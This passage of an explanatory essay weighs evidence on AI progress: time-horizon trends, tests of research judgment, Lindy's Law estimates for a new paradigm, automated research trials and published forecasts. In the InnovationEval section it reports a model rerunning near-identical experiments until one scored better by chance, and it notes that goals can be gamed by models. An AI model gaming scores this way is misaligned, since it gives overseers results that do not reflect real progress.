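AI still fails five projects out of six, but the growth in its success rate is more informative about whether the gap is widening. The odds of success rose from about 1 to 39 to about 1 to 5.2, or 7.5-fold, in roughly nine months. In METR's formula with a slope of 1, the odds are proportional to the time horizon, so the horizon also grew 7.5-fold. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give 5.7-fold growth over the same period. The comparison is crude, because difficulty on these projects depends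 on much besides length, and the starting figure rests on only six successes. But if the gap were widening, the index should have risen more slowly than METR's trend, and it seems to have risen at least as fast.

The index supports the constant-gap reading for messy work but provides less evidence about judgment. Many of the failures came from problems such as damaged files and missing parts, and evaluators nearly always agreed on whether a piece of work was acceptable. A developer could collect thousands of such verdicts and train on them.

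### Designing evaluations and judging proposals

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that test judgment more directly. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the work useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that AI benchmarks poorly represent real use, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He thinks researchers need to do much more of this kind of testing before they can say how models perform on such work.

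Still, the designs had improved. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can clear METR's bar and still be one that its staff wouldn't use. Kinniment and colleagues also report improvement on hard-to-score tasks more generally. This is evidence against the strict version of the missing-ability reading, under which a year of better models should have made no difference. It doesn't show whether the gap is constant or widening, because nobody knows how many doublings of a time horizon separate the two ratings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

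The best evidence that models lack some human ability comes from TASTE, a test of judging research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimate that people would score 77%. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

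These are among the strongest models in the world, and Astra is from the same family that mastered ARC-AGI-3. If judgment improved along with everything else, they should have beaten the August result. But the test has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60% is uncertain by about ten points either way. The best model in August may have been barely better than guessing, and the later models may be no worse. A model that guessed at random would score below 50% almost half the time. Still, the two rounds show no large improvement, which counts against the expectation that judgment will improve as the time horizon grows.

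Training might not produce this ability because it may take a year to find out whether a research proposal was good, which is too long to wait for a reward. Developers could let a model grade proposals instead. If graders were right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority of 101 of them would be right about 98% of the time, which is accurate enough to train on. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if the graders are right only half the time, adding more of them doesn't make the majority more accurate.

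OpenAI's researchers mostly agree that they still have better judgment than the models. iXBT reports that staff working on post-training and safety credited people with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on pretraining had developed some ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better at picking ideas but was not at all sure this would last. These researchers are judging their own importance, so they probably favour humans a little. However, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote at OpenAI in the first eight months of 2026, which supports the researchers' view without relying on their self-assessment.

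The agents are still useful despite their weak judgment. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. People evidently supply the judgment and let agents do the rest. This can speed up research a great deal, but if judgment is a separate ability, the time people spend on it will increasingly limit how fast research can go.

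The evidence so far best supports the constant-gap reading for messy work that somebody can still mark, such as freelance projects. The gap may widen at high reliability, but the case for this depends heavily on one company's data and one way of drawing the curve. The missing-ability reading is a serious possibility for choosing between research ideas, but it rests on too few examples.

### Measurements that would decide

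OpenAI could test Naam's claim with data it already has. To keep the mix of tasks constant, it could save a few hundred that researchers delegated in March 2026, including short ones, and give them to each new model with the code restored to its state at the time. If the gap is constant, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 should reach about 2 hours 45 minutes a year later. If the gap keeps growing at the rate in the table, the horizon will be about 25 minutes. That difference is large enough to detect even with considerable error in the estimates.

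Researchers could test whether messiness causes the gap by writing two versions of each task. One would be the employee's original request, with its missing details and dependence on other people's work, and the other would have a full specification and an automatic test. Because the subject and amount of work would be the same, any difference in success would come from the messiness. Repeating the comparison over several generations of models would show whether that difference grows.

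In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A script's running time is easy to check. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a task that is harder to check, such as planning a study, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which model had helped. If the plans made with Fable 5 were no better, that would suggest its gains on the script do not carry over to tasks that require judgment.

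TASTE mainly needs to be larger. Reliably detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes roughly 350 pairs, nearly four times as many as it has. It would also help to use proposals that somebody has since carried out and ask which one worked, because experts can also be wrong about which ideas are promising. Such tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks at more than a million dollars, and research projects take longer than 32 hours.

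Only developers can run the most direct test of a missing ability. They have copies of each model from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and could have both copies judge the same large set of research proposals. If the training makes the time horizon several times longer while the proposal scores stay flat, and this happens again with the next, larger model, present training does not improve judgment. If the scores rise each time, judgment improves as a by-product of training on other things, and developers can use the size of the rise to estimate how long models will take to match people.

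## How long a new paradigm would take if one is needed

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that human-level AI could arrive sooner than the decades many people expect if, as critics claim, it needs a basic method that nobody has yet made to work. In his view, even someone who accepts the critics' premise should see a 25% chance of the next paradigm arriving within three to five years.

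### The rule behind the estimate

Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer one should expect it to continue. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a precise version in 1993. Imagine a wait of which a years have passed, and assume that the present is a random moment in it. There is then a 10% chance that we are in the first tenth of the wait, a 50% chance that we are in the first half, and so on. At least t more years remain if the a years make up no more than a/(a + t) of the whole. So

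P(at least t more years) = a/(a + t)

This equals one half when t = a, so the median remaining wait equals the wait so far. It equals three quarters when t = a/3, so there is a 25% chance of the wait ending by then. The transformer is nine years old, which gives a median of nine more years and a 25% chance of a successor within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it 16 years old and gives a median of 16 more years and a 25% chance of a successor within about five.

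The formula also partly supports the critics, because it implies a 25% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that deep learning's takes more than 48. Alexander needs only the odds of an early arrival, because he is answering people who dismiss that possibility.

Caves's *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* recounts Gott's favourite case, the Berlin Wall. When Gott saw the wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later.

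In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves argues that the usual derivation of Gott's rule is flawed because its argument about a random moment works only while the age is unknown. Once we know that a years have passed, the chance of at least t more is S(a + t)/S(a), where S(x) is the chance that a wait of this kind lasts at least x years. That agrees with Gott's rule only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, so that doubling x halves the chance. Caves would use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

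In his baseball example, the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning the World Series by 1996, so the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Treating them as one of 30 equally good teams gives 26%. They won in 2005. Knowing how titles are won was more useful than knowing how long it had been since the last one, and the same would be true of paradigm shifts if we knew how they come about.

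### Which events count

Alexander also lists smaller landmarks, and the rule gives very different answers depending on which of them the missing method has to match.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | Median wait | 25% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to reason (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
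| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

People already disagree about whether reasoning models were a paradigm shift, and that choice alone changes the median from two years to nine.

The historical record is too short to test the rule properly. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have predicted a median wait of nine more years. The next advance on Alexander's list came 34 years later. Under the rule, the chance of a wait at least that long was about one in five. But his list omits backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust each weight in a network, which became popular in 1986. If it counts, the wait was ten years, close to the predicted median. The list also includes more advances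 from recent years, perhaps because progress has sped up, or perhaps because the minor ones haven't been forgotten yet.

A bigger problem is that the rule estimates the wait for *some* shift of a given size, whereas human-level AI needs the right one. LeCun's world models might succeed without resolving Sutton's complaint about learning after release. If each new paradigm had a 50% chance of supplying what is missing, the 25% chance within three years would fall to about 12%, or slightly more because a second shift could follow within that time.

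### More researchers, looking in fewer places

The next paradigm may be harder to find than the last one. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, which has tended to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them at an unprecedented rate. One estimate for research in general is that productivity per researcher halves every 13 years. At that rate, a field would need to double in size every 13 years to keep its pace, and AI has grown much faster than that.

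Whether productivity really is falling is disputed, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes. For AI in particular, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

More researchers help less if they all work on the same thing. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how unevenly keywords were used in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It used a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a single keyword gets nearly all of it. The coefficient hardly changed until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. More than half of the researchers who changed subfield moved into AI.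 Lu and colleagues argue that a breakthrough combines ideas that the dominant paradigm has not absorbed, so a field that converges on that paradigm uses up the ideas needed to develop a successor.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) uses a different measure, comparing the words in pairs of papers, and also finds that computer science is narrowing. But the narrowing was under way well before language models, at a nearly constant rate, and has slowed slightly since 2021. The transformer may therefore have been part of an existing trend more than the start of a new one.

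A narrower field also doesn't necessarily have fewer people working on alternatives. If their share fell from 50% to 20% while the field grew fivefold, their number would double. Lu and colleagues themselves found that AI has been producing more new ideas than the rest of computer science and abandoning fewer. Their evidence is a good reason not to assume that ten times as many researchers will find a successor ten times as fast, but it doesn't show that the search has slowed.

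The next paradigm may already exist in some neglected paper. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a discussion with Burry and others, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people expected general AI to come from agents that start blank and learn through increasingly hard tasks. Pretraining on large datasets was then a side experiment. If today's equivalent has already been published, the shift will take only as long as somebody needs to notice it and make it work at scale.

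### From a working idea to wide use

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up. He expects that developers would not have to repeat this with a new method, because a company that bet on one in 2030 could immediately give it enormous computing power.

Training models to reason is the best recent example of how long a new paradigm takes. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method that had a model write out its reasoning and then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, two and a half years later, in September 2024. By October 2025, every major general-purpose model was receiving reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that were building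 practice environments for this training by that December. The idea took about three and a half years to spread through the industry, but only 13 months of that came after the first product.

This was an unusually easy change, since developers could add the new training to models they already had. A method that replaced pretraining would need new data and software, and possibly different chips. According to one reply to *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay about AI that works more like a brain, someone could explain the core of a modern language model in a 30-page guide, but getting that core to work took many years of research.

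If another of Alexander's arguments is right, the date of the next paradigm hardly matters. He thinks companies won't risk a new method while the old one still improves with scaling. If it stops improving, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, and then progress at the same rate from where it left off. This is the least convincing part of his case. LeCun's prototypes can't write code or hold a conversation, so a company that switched to them today would lose most of what its models can do. Progress could resume from the same point only if the new method could build on the old models, as reasoning did, or caught up with them very quickly.

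### Whether AI could find it

METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI help with research. If AI also doubled the rate at which researchers try out new paradigms, the transformer's median of nine years would fall to four and a half, and the 25% point would come after 18 months. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks using the current method, with people still directing the research.

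The history of the transformer gives some reason for optimism. According to Patel, Sholto Douglas argues that researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because many of them had already seen the uses of attention, its main ingredient. An AI system that tried every promising combination of known ideas might have found it sooner.

So far, automated researchers have done this only within narrow limits. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* describes ASI-ARCH, a system that ran 1,773 experiments on its own and found 105 new network designs with excellent results. All 105 were variants of linear attention, a known type of design that reduces the computation needed to process long texts.

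Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests more original work. Owen reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's technique trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, adjusted for its slower training, and seems to have copied older methods to do so. Fable 5 achieved none of it and reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

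The target was an ordinary improvement to current methods, far smaller than a new paradigm. One target and a few runs are weak evidence, though, and Owen thinks models from a year earlier would have done much worse.

Critics also doubt that searching for higher scores would lead to a new paradigm. Cindy Wu objected to Patel's forecast, arguing that someone has to define the score first, and that turning a vague goal into one that a model can't game is most of the work. Patel answered that general advances show up even on narrow tests. The inventors of the transformer wanted better translations, and developers first tried out reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs.

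That is true of methods that win early, but for decades neural networks lacked the data and computing power to beat their rivals. A system searching for the best scores of 1995 would have discarded them. The choice of score can also favour existing methods. Pretraining loss, for example, would be a poor test of LeCun's designs, which deliberately don't predict the raw details of their input. Patel suggests tests that any method could take, such as whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Those would be much fairer, but a promising new method might still score zero on them for years.

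Human researchers may be the first to benefit from AI that is good at engineering. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, but he doesn't expect this to make the models themselves "dramatically different in nature". He also thinks good ideas will become more valuable once they are easy to carry out. A researcher who once needed a team of engineers to test an unfashionable idea may soon need only an AI agent and some chips.

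### What the forecasters are predicting

Published forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they concern different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed a standing panel in April and May 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) questioned Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

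| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
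| Patel | 13 November | AI matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The panel gave an 80% chance that the milestone would come before 2100, which puts its even-odds date in the late 2050s. Its members were forecasting an outcome and could assume any method of reaching it. They also answered before most of the year's results came out. Their median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed. That is a reason to suspect the panel's later dates are also too cautious, though a forecast about software tasks is only loosely connected to one about every office job.

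Erdil's date depends mainly on how far AI can speed up its own development with a fixed stock of chips and data. He gives a 10–20% chance that this produces a very large leap within three years, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil used to expect a much longer wait. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, because he thought acting competently in the world might be much harder than specialised intelligence. That argument resembles the critics' case that AI is missing an ability, which his current argument does not assume.

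The AI Futures Project gets its 2027 date by extrapolating trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out, so it assumes that steadily improving present methods will be enough to reach its first milestone, automating AI research. New methods would come after that. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once AI does the research, and Patel expects automated researchers to discover how to learn as people do.

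Both forecasts are weakest if AI research itself requires the missing ability. If models can't judge which strange idea deserves a year of work, we can't rely on them to find the method that would give them that judgment, and how long it takes again depends on human researchers. The AI Futures forecasts also change a lot with recent news. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in early 2026, according to FutureSearch. Lifland then moved his median for the first milestone from about 2030 to 2027 in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, according to thezvi.

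Only Alexander, of these forecasters, starts by assuming that a new paradigm is necessary, and he offers a rule of thumb instead of a model. Some of the disagreement should be settled soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If present methods achieve both, LeCun and Chollet will lose two of their better examples of abilities that they say need a new paradigm.
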